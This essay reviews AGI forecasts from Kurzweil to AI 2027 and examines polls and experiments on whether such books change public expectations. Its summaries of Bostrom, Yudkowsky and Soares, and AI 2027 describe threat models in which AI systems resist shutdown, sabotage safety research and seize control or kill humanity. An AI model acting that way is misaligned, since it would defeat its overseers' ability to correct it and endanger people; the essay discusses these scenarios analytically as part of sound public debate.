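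The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of argument famous in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress compounds. He traced the computing power a dollar could buy back to the mechanical calculators of around 1900, long before microchips, and concluded that the trend would outlast any one kind of hardware. Since 1999 he has forecast that a machine will pass for a person in conversation by 2029. In 2005 he added 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when machine intelligence will so far exceed today's human intelligence that it transforms human life. The 2024 book keeps both dates.

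The calculation behind the hardware forecast needs only three numbers:

years to the goal = doubling time × log₂ (computing power needed ÷ computing power available)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. If an affordable computer can do 10¹⁰ calculations a second and the brain does 10¹⁶, which was Kurzweil's figure in 2005, the computer must become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is about 30 years. If the brain does only 10¹⁴, a hundredth as much, the computer matches it about 6.6 doublings sooner, because log₂ 100 is about 6.6, and the wait is about ten years shorter. The table gives the wait in years for other combinations.

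| Calculations a second needed to match the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 10¹⁶ | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 10¹⁸ | 27 | 40 | 53 |

This gives Kurzweil a good answer to critics who object that nobody knows how much computing the brain does. Even a very large error in that estimate shifts the date by only about a decade. The table also shows that misjudging the doubling time by six months can shift the date just as much, a weakness that gets less attention.

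Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed fell from 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second in 1999 to about 10¹⁴ in 2024, yet his predicted date for AGI is still 2029. The formula gives a date only for the hardware. In the first two books, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020 and allowed most of another decade for the software, a figure based on his judgment rather than a trend line.

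Kurzweil has to assume that calculations per second measure what matters about a brain, and that somebody will work out how to turn them into intelligence soon after they become cheap. He expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying how each region works. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that this work would slow down, because the brain looks more complicated the more closely scientists study it. Kurzweil replied that the human genome, after compression, holds only about 50 million bytes, so the brain's basic design can't be more complicated than that. His reply puts a limit on the design's complexity but doesn't establish how long people will take to work it out.

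More recent figures can be used to test the assumption. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an imagined history of the near future, estimates in a footnote that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, which gives a total of about 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, took about 2×10²⁵, according to the same scenario, or about twenty times as many as a person's brain performs by age 30. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any 30-year-old but still couldn't do most 30-year-olds' jobs. Matching the brain's arithmetic was clearly not enough, at least with the training methods of 2023. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a useful structure before it learned anything.

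Even so, Kurzweil's bet on computing power looks much better now than it did to most critics in 2005. Researchers built today's models by training large neural networks on text, not by copying the brain region by region, and found that performance improved fairly steadily as they added computing power and data. A shortage of cheap computing had been a large part of what held AI back, as Moravec and Kurzweil supposed. But the brain turned out to be a poor guide to how much computing would be enough, and later forecasters have mostly compared new models with older ones instead.

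### What if somebody builds superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided making a forecast like Kurzweil's in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. He wrote that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close, though he thought one fairly likely this century. He joked that twenty years is an ideal distance for a prediction, near enough to get attention but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by the time it fails. He also reported surveys of experts, whose combined median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought the experts gave too little weight to late dates.

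Bostrom's main argument starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could have almost any aim, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve if the machine has more resources and nobody switches it off. A superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore take control from people without wishing them harm.

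Bostrom also asked how fast a machine might pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He defined the rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, that effort grows as the machine improves, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. This is a more careful version of the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1959. Bostrom thought a slow transition less likely than a fast or moderate one. He argued only that this last stretch could be quick, but a reader can easily conclude that superintelligence is near.

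Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach a starker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, breaks their case into premises. Three are explicit: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that kills us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review identifies two more that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on but barely defend: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense.

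Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on what a superintelligence would want. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they compare training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only reproduction, but it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. Similarly, a company might train a chatbot to keep users talking and get a machine that, once powerful enough, prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones and has no use for people. The comparison makes it plausible that training can miss its target, but an analogy can't easily settle how far it misses or whether developers could notice and correct the problem in time. The reviewer in The Argument was unsure both before and after reading the book whether people could safely shape an AI's wants.

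Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for superintelligence in their book. They argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when its timing is not, just as we can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's earlier, less cautious claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone who is overconfident and always predicting doom can still be right.

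The book's urgency comes from its warning that superintelligence would be fatal whenever it arrived, combined with AI companies' stated plans to build it now. The authors therefore see no safe time to wait, and they want a worldwide ban that governments would enforce as they do nuclear treaties. The reviewer in The Argument roughly accepts the warning but doubts that the companies will succeed, agreeing that a general superintelligence could kill everyone while betting that current projects will produce systems that are superhuman only in some respects.

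### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student. He attributed this to more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for changes such as giving a chatbot tools or time to think. He counted the gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computing power and algorithms had each been contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, and he expected the two together to add another three to six by the end of 2027, most likely about five. He thought that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce something able to do an AI researcher's job.

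Aschenbrenner used Kurzweil's method, but he compared each model with the one before, so he didn't need an estimate of the brain. He assumed that the next hundred-thousandfold increase would add as much ability as the last one, and that "preschooler" and "high-school student" were points on a scale that continues to "researcher". GPT-4 could pass exams that most adults can't, but it failed at tasks that a child finds easy, so it didn't fit any single point on that scale. The labels made a real trend look like a measurement of general ability.

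He then argued that progress would feed on itself. Once companies can run millions of automated researchers, they might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and go on to superintelligence. He expected the American government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028 because China would be trying to steal or match it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had appealed to competition with Japan in much the same way.

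*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents similar ideas as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also worked at OpenAI. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. They deny that talk of superintelligence within the decade is "just hype".

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without the agents. China narrows the gap in early 2027 by stealing one of the company's models. That year, the agents progress from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every mental task. Then staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides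 not to, and by 2030 the AIs run nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design and keeps control. Lifland admits in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that people in the second ending get luckier than they should.

For the story's timeline up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For later events, they relied on the feedback loop and on judgment. They estimate that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest. If AI researchers made algorithms improve four times as fast while computing power grew at the same pace, overall progress would be only about twice as fast. Their median guess was roughly that AI would go from automated engineering to full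 superintelligence within 2027, though they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

The early date rested largely on Kokotajlo's intuition. According to Lifland, when the project began Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train them on those. The forecast also depends on automated coding speeding up research as a whole. Faster coding helps much less if experiments are slow because computing power is scarce or because the agents lack the judgment to choose the right ones.

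The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the single year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, but readers could easily mistake it for their best estimate. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians are later because delays can stretch for decades. Alexander subtitled his announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the authors added a note at the top of the scenario saying they didn't know exactly when AGI would come. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* pointed out that nobody involved was even 95% sure of AI on that scale within twenty years, and predicted that many readers would miss this.

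### The conjunction problem

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed, with professional forecasters, that added detail can make a less probable event seem more likely. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would follow. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the typical answer was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

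A long chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones do. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who accepts each step may finish the story close to 80% confident in the ending.

Kokotajlo accepts the point, calling the chance of exactly this scenario "extremely small" in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He defends the exercise because it forces the writer to think things through. During one of the team's war games, for instance, a player proposed using advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector. Participants realised that this could make a treaty between the United States and China enforceable, but also set off a coup. Kokotajlo hoped that other people would write rival scenarios, so that readers would see many possible futures,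 but the team's contest drew only about 15 entries, mostly poor.

Lifland defends the detailed forecast in AXRP by arguing that a vague one is more likely to be true but less useful. The team tried to choose what they thought most likely on the main questions, then filled in details they knew to be improbable. They put the probability of the AIs developing the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland also notes that a writer who picks the most likely event at every point will describe a future that is too quiet. If a startling event has a 3% chance each month, leaving it out is the best guess for any single month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%.

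These replies work for the story's details, such as J. D. Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo says he isn't arguing that Vance will win. AGI could arrive on the same date under another president, so multiplying in the chance of a Vance victory would make the forecast look less likely than it is. Other steps are harder to replace. Nearly every quick route to superintelligence by the end of 2027 requires agents to learn to handle long projects and to speed up research a great deal, so the 33% calculation is fair when it covers steps like these.

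Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic by adding steps until the answer is close to zero. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander considers the objection that AI must first become smarter than people, then spread through the economy, then overcome humanity's head start, and that each stage could fail or take decades. He replies that it's hard to choose honest numbers that leave less than a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. That depends a lot on the numbers, since five steps at 60% each come to about 8%, and five at 50% come to about 3%. Few people could say which is right for events that have never happened, so the multiplication is mostly useful for finding which steps are worth arguing about.

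*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind *AI 2027*, presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its front page sums up *AI 2027* as a prediction that the race to build superhuman AI would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That is a much broader claim than the plot of *AI 2027*, and readers should hold the team to it rather than to the plot.

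### Reporting from inside the companies

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, relies on insiders' accounts in *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026. The book covers the decade from 2015 and draws on more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as unpublished company documents, according to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). The description defines AGI as a computer system that can outdo people at almost anything.

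Roose argues that the change has already begun. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes him calling this the period in which "the human monopoly on intelligence ended". He follows researchers who trained models to predict the next word, on the theory that a model could get very good at this only by learning a lot about the world. He ends by worrying that time is running out to align these machines with human values. The executives' fears aren't new. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) notes that he shows them fighting over the danger for a decade or more.

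Insiders see systems and results long before the public does, so their testimony is useful. But it is biased, because people who think AGI is impossible or far off seldom spend ten years at a company set up to build it. The opinions in 150 interviews also aren't independent when the people interviewed have worked together, read the same essays and hired one another. Their accounts are strong evidence of what the companies are trying to do and what the companies' models could do at the time. But their predictions of when AGI will arrive are extrapolations, like everyone else's, and many of them have money at stake.

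### The opposing books

Not all the sceptical books deny that AGI is possible. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024, updated in 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly criticise existing products. They use "snake oil" for AI that doesn't and can't work as its sellers promise, and they find most of it in predictive AI, which companies and governments use to guess what individuals will do. In one of their examples, 160 research teams received thousands of facts about children's lives and competed to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions. The best entries barely beat a simple formula with four variables. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more powerful software won't help much, because lives depend on accidents that aren't recorded in any data set. This is a strong argument against selling such predictions to courts and employers, but it has little bearing on AGI, because the ability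 to foresee accidents isn't a requirement for AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress toward AGI as a ladder. Each rung is a way of computing that lets people get a machine to do a new task with less effort than before. The ladder starts from hardware built for one purpose and rises through programmable computers, computers that store their programs, machine learning, deep learning, models pretrained on large amounts of data, and models trained to follow instructions. Researchers on each rung could not see how many more there were, and the ladder may stop short of AGI. This is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that the next rung is the last and confident predictions of a long climb. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a different case for patience, that the effects of AI will take decades because companies, hospitals and governments change their habits slowly, even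 when a better tool is available. If they are right, a machine capable enough to count as AGI could arrive soon without transforming the economy as quickly as *AI 2027* describes.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term that lumps unrelated kinds of automation together and makes them all sound like minds. Bender has long argued that a language model learns which words go together without learning what they refer to, and that fluent text seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning. On this view, adding computing power produces better imitations of language but no progress towards a mind. Bender and Hanna also object to treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more of, an idea they trace to IQ testing and its racist history. They think people who promise paradise from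 AGI and people who fear extinction make the same mistake, and that both distract from current harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data. They advise readers to ask what exactly a system automates, how its makers tested it and who benefits.

Those questions are useful whatever one thinks about AGI, and the harms they describe don't depend on how capable the models become. The claim about meaning is harder to reconcile with recent results. A generous reader can find sense in an empty paragraph, but a computer can test whether a program runs and check a mathematical proof line by line. Models now do well at writing both. Bender and Hanna could answer that producing a correct proof isn't the same as understanding it. That may be true, but most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, are based on what a system can do, not on whether it understands.

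Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology campaigner, is more interested in how employers use AI than in whether it has a mind. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to serve one, like a delivery driver whose van monitors mistakes and sets the pace. Doctorow argues that people can lose their jobs to an AI that can't do them, because a salesman only has to convince the boss that it can. In his example, a hospital with software that reads medical scans could have its radiologists take a second look whenever the software disagrees with them, which would cost more and catch more tumours. He expects investors to prefer that the hospital dismiss most of its radiologists and keep a few to approve the software's work and take the blame for its errors.

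On AGI, Doctorow compares the hope that better language models will become intelligent to the hope that breeding faster horses will eventually produce a locomotive. The comparison is circular. A faster horse is no more like a locomotive than a slow one, but each generation of language models has done work that the previous one couldn't, and the disagreement is about how far that will go. His argument about radiologists doesn't depend on this comparison, because it holds even if the software stays mediocre, and hospitals would have a stronger reason to dismiss people if the software became good.

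## Do these books change what the public expects?

Few people will read any of these books. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a book that sold 100,000 copies there, an excellent result for serious non-fiction, would reach about one adult in 2,700. A poll of 1,000 adults would probably include no readers. If the books change what the public expects of AI, they must do so mostly indirectly, through reviews, interviews, podcasts and politicians.

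### How a book reaches people who haven't read it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and soon appeared on two *New York Times* bestseller lists, at number seven for combined print and electronic non-fiction and number eight for hardcovers. The forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* records both positions. One commenter noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what a place on the list implied. The list ranks a week's sales against those of other books but gives no totals, so a place on it doesn't show how many copies were sold. Another commenter thought that bookshops consult the list when choosing stock. If so, a high position helps to sell more copies.

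On Apple Books, the publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) says that *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it among the best books of the year. Only 78 customers had rated it there. Many more people will have seen the lists and learned the title and perhaps a sentence about the contents. That would tell them almost nothing about most books, but Yudkowsky and Soares put their whole conclusion in the title.

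Supporters have sometimes treated praise as a sign of influence. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a pre-publication post, describes the book's reception as "remarkably strong" and quotes scientists and academics who admired it. The writer had expected few people to put their names to such a blunt warning, and the endorsements are good evidence that this expectation was too low. They can't show whether the book changed anyone's mind, because the endorsers may already have agreed with it.

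*AI 2027* is free to read online, so it has no sales figures. The charity 80,000 Hours retold it in a YouTube video that drew millions of views, and Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. It is much harder to find out whether it affected his decisions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) credit the scenario with a burst of media attention but doubt that this led many people to act. They suggest that the story feels unrealistic to most people because they have a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth. This bias is well established in other settings, but the researchers didn't test for it in readers of *AI 2027*.

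*The AGI Chronicles* had the easiest route to a large audience. On his website, Roose calls it an instant *New York Times* bestseller but gives no sales figures. *The Atlantic*, where he is now a contributing writer, printed an excerpt about the feud between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He co-hosts a twice-weekly podcast about AI in partnership with the public radio network NPR, which chose the book for its *Book of the Day* feature. CBS News headlined its interview, *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), with his remark that we face "very intelligent, charming sociopaths".

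Most of a book's reasoning doesn't reach these audiences. Roose wrote a history of three companies over ten years, but Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) opens with warnings that AI could escape and kill everyone on earth. Someone who heard only the introduction would learn that serious people are frightened, but little about why or how soon they expect trouble. *AI 2027* is especially easy to distort because people repeat the date in its title and leave out the authors' later median estimates.

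### When people expect AGI

Americans expected human-level machines soon long before the recent books appeared. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028, a 70% chance by 2038 and an 88% chance by 2068. AI researchers surveyed in the same period gave a 50% chance only by 2061. The public survey predates ChatGPT, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Kurzweil's books and many films about robots had already appeared, but nobody knows how much either contributed to these expectations.

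The shortest timelines come from the AIMS survey of American attitudes to AI, which *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Between May and July 2023, the researchers asked 1,099 adults to guess how many years remained until various kinds of AI arrived. The median answer was two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. According to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the researchers did not define these terms because they wanted to learn what people already took them to mean.

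It is hard to tell what the respondents took the terms to mean. They expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most experts use the two terms for much the same thing. Some may have thought that "general" meant "in general use", which would make two years a sensible answer. The survey therefore shows that many Americans expected something called AGI very soon, but not that they expected the machines in Aschenbrenner's essay.

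The AIMS medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". This can change the median greatly, as a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) shows. Of a random sample of 4,046 people invited between June and October 2024, 1,026 took part. Asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, 71.6% said it never would, and about one in eight expected it within ten years. The median answer is therefore "never", but it becomes 11 to 15 years if we drop the people who gave that answer, as the AIMS researchers did. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper could use the first to report that the public dismisses AGI and the second to report that the public expects it by the late 2030s.

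Even the number of sceptics depends on the question. When researchers in the main 2023 AIMS survey asked how many years it would take for AI to be sentient, 10% of people said it never would be. When they asked the same people whether AI could ever be sentient, and also offered "not sure" as an answer, 24% said it could not and 38% were unsure. People seem to give a number when researchers ask for one, whether or not they have thought about it before.

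The Swedish answers don't fit together well either. More people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected machines able to do every job (28%). Someone could consistently believe this, for instance if they thought a superintelligent machine might be unable to do physical work, but it seems likelier that people imagined different things when answering the two questions. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made people more sceptical, because it has that effect on experts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, a small change in the question moved the combined forecast by almost seventy years. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for full automation of every occupation being possible only by 2116.

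Giving people a description doesn't necessarily lengthen their timelines. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted in autumn 2025, that briefly explained the terms before asking about them. Of these adults, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute, which campaigns for slower development of AI, described the first figure as a majority, although it is just under half. The poll makes it harder to attribute the AIMS result entirely to missing definitions, although a brief description still leaves people to imagine most of the details.

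The public becomes more cautious than the experts when the question is about a concrete task. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2028 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. So members of the public can believe that AGI is two years away and that a good automated programmer is eleven years away, depending on which question a researcher asks.

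The same panel's estimates allow a rough check on the books' influence. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between the two rounds. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Whatever raised the specialists' expectations had little effect on the public panel, even though many of its members had been especially keen participants in earlier research. If only a few of them had read a book, it could still have changed those readers' expectations a great deal.

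The answers a survey offers matter too. The forum essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) objects to another of the institute's questions, which asked what percentage of the panel would pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. According to the essay, even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it, so anyone who expected less than that had no suitable answer.

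Comparing different polls from different years can't show how a book affected public expectations. Repeating the same question is more useful. Public First's *What does the public …* found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. It also found that 44% didn't know that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, an ambition that all the recent books about AGI take as their starting point.

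### What experiments have found

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effect of everything else that happens in the same year, because researchers decide at random who sees the message.

The most relevant study, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025), tested the effect of predicted dates on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and answered questions about worry and policy.

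Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing work, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups who read a passage were, when combined, more concerned than the control group but no more supportive of the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable than an imminent one.

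That explanation is plausible but tentative. Two groups' results can fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance even when they differ very little. The groups had only about 610 people each. On a question that splits people evenly, chance can produce a gap of five or six percentage points between groups of that size, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It would probably have detected a large one, which many writers assume exists when they put an early date in a title.

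The experiment ran in March 2024, when readers had to take the experts' word for what was coming. A reader who has since watched an AI agent do a colleague's work might respond differently to the same passage. Menon and Zhang also didn't test whether people trusted the experts, so the early dates may have failed because readers didn't believe them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does, as critics such as Bender and Hanna often claim. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain with about 10,800 participants. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

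The headlines about extinction made people more afraid of extinction but no less concerned about present harms. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that participants in every case worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about a future catastrophe. This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply push out the other in a reader's mind. It doesn't settle the matter for newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and discussing extinction leaves less of both for bias.

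Together, the two studies suggest that a short text can make people more worried about its subject, but that giving an earlier date adds little to their worry. Authors who warn about AI may therefore gain less from an early date than they expect. They also take a risk by giving one, because an early date is the first part of a forecast to fail.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three warnings on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four warnings each time. Warnings about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

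The researchers have an interest in the outcome. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. The other two work for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The foundation's earlier survey had already pointed to jobs and relationships as the best themes. But the researchers also say that warnings of extinction moved them to take up the cause, so they had some reason to hope for a different result.

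The test's method is a bigger limitation than the motive behind it. Making people choose between messages ranks the messages, but even the lowest-ranked one can persuade. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did very badly. The test also measured which words might get someone to sign a petition or contact a representative. A person could find the extinction message the least compelling of four and still come away thinking AGI was closer than they had thought.

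Trippenbach and colleagues go further when they explain the result, arguing that people defend themselves against reminders of death, so a title like Yudkowsky and Soares's may catch attention but then lead most people to dismiss it. They took this explanation from general research on how people respond to mortality, and nobody in their experiment read the book.

### Whole books, repetition and powerful readers

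Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Trippenbach and colleagues all used short texts, which are a poor substitute for a 250-page book. A book's author has room to answer objections, and a reader who finishes it has spent hours with one side of the argument. That could make a book far more persuasive than a headline. It could also make it less persuasive, since a careful reader has time to notice the weak steps. These studies don't show which happens more often.

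Surveys of readers wouldn't answer the question either, because people choose their books. Someone who buys *The AI Con* probably distrusted AI companies already, and someone who buys *The Singularity Is Nearer* probably hoped Kurzweil was right. To test the effect properly, researchers could recruit people willing to read either a book about AGI or a book about something else, assign the books at random, and ask for the same forecasts before, just after and six months after reading. The forecasts at six months would matter most, because people forget most of what they read.

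The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of repetition. Each participant saw a message once or for a few minutes, but the public has heard about imminent AGI for years from executives, columnists, films and books. Repetition might gradually make the idea seem normal. It might equally have had its full effect before the experiments began, which would help explain why one more paragraph with a date in it made so little difference to people in 2024.

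A book can matter even if the public never notices it. Research on elections since the 1940s, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, has found that many voters take their views from better-informed people around them rather than directly from the media. A few thousand readers could therefore matter a lot if they include journalists, officials and investors. But a book's influence on such readers is hard to measure, because they have many other sources and good reasons to say afterwards that they reached their views on their own. The best-documented precedent, *The Fifth Generation*, is weak evidence of such influence, because officials already feared Japan before the book came out.

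### Learning from the news and from using AI

People may also have changed their views because AI itself changed. Between late 2021 and spring 2023, before most of these books had appeared, the share of Americans in the AIMS survey who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. In the same period, ChatGPT was released, a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient, and an open letter called for a pause in AI development.

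Internet searches suggest that news stories can reach people whom warnings about extinction don't. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after each of the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searches are a crude measure, since people can worry without searching, but the timing strongly suggests that the news reports caused the rise.

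A larger shift came in September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted companies to slow down but not stop. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

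These figures look far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race, and in March 2025 it found 37%. Part of the difference must come from wording, because it is easier to agree that future AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Still, a gap of 36 points is large, and the earlier fall from 46% to 37% makes it hard to attribute the rise to a steady effect of the growing number of books.

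Alarm about extinction doesn't seem to have spread to other concerns about AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had similarly found more worry about familiar dangers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans held that view, compared with 49% in the AIMS survey of 2023. The September and October polls asked about danger and speed, and someone can fear AI without expecting AGI by any particular year.

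Personal experience of AI may also change what people expect from it. YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce the number of jobs* (2026) found that by February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, with younger adults more likely than older ones to have tried it. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI that year after two years of warming to it, and that young adults had cooled most. Their greater experience of AI may explain this, but so may the fact that they are looking for their first jobs, and the figures can't show which mattered more.

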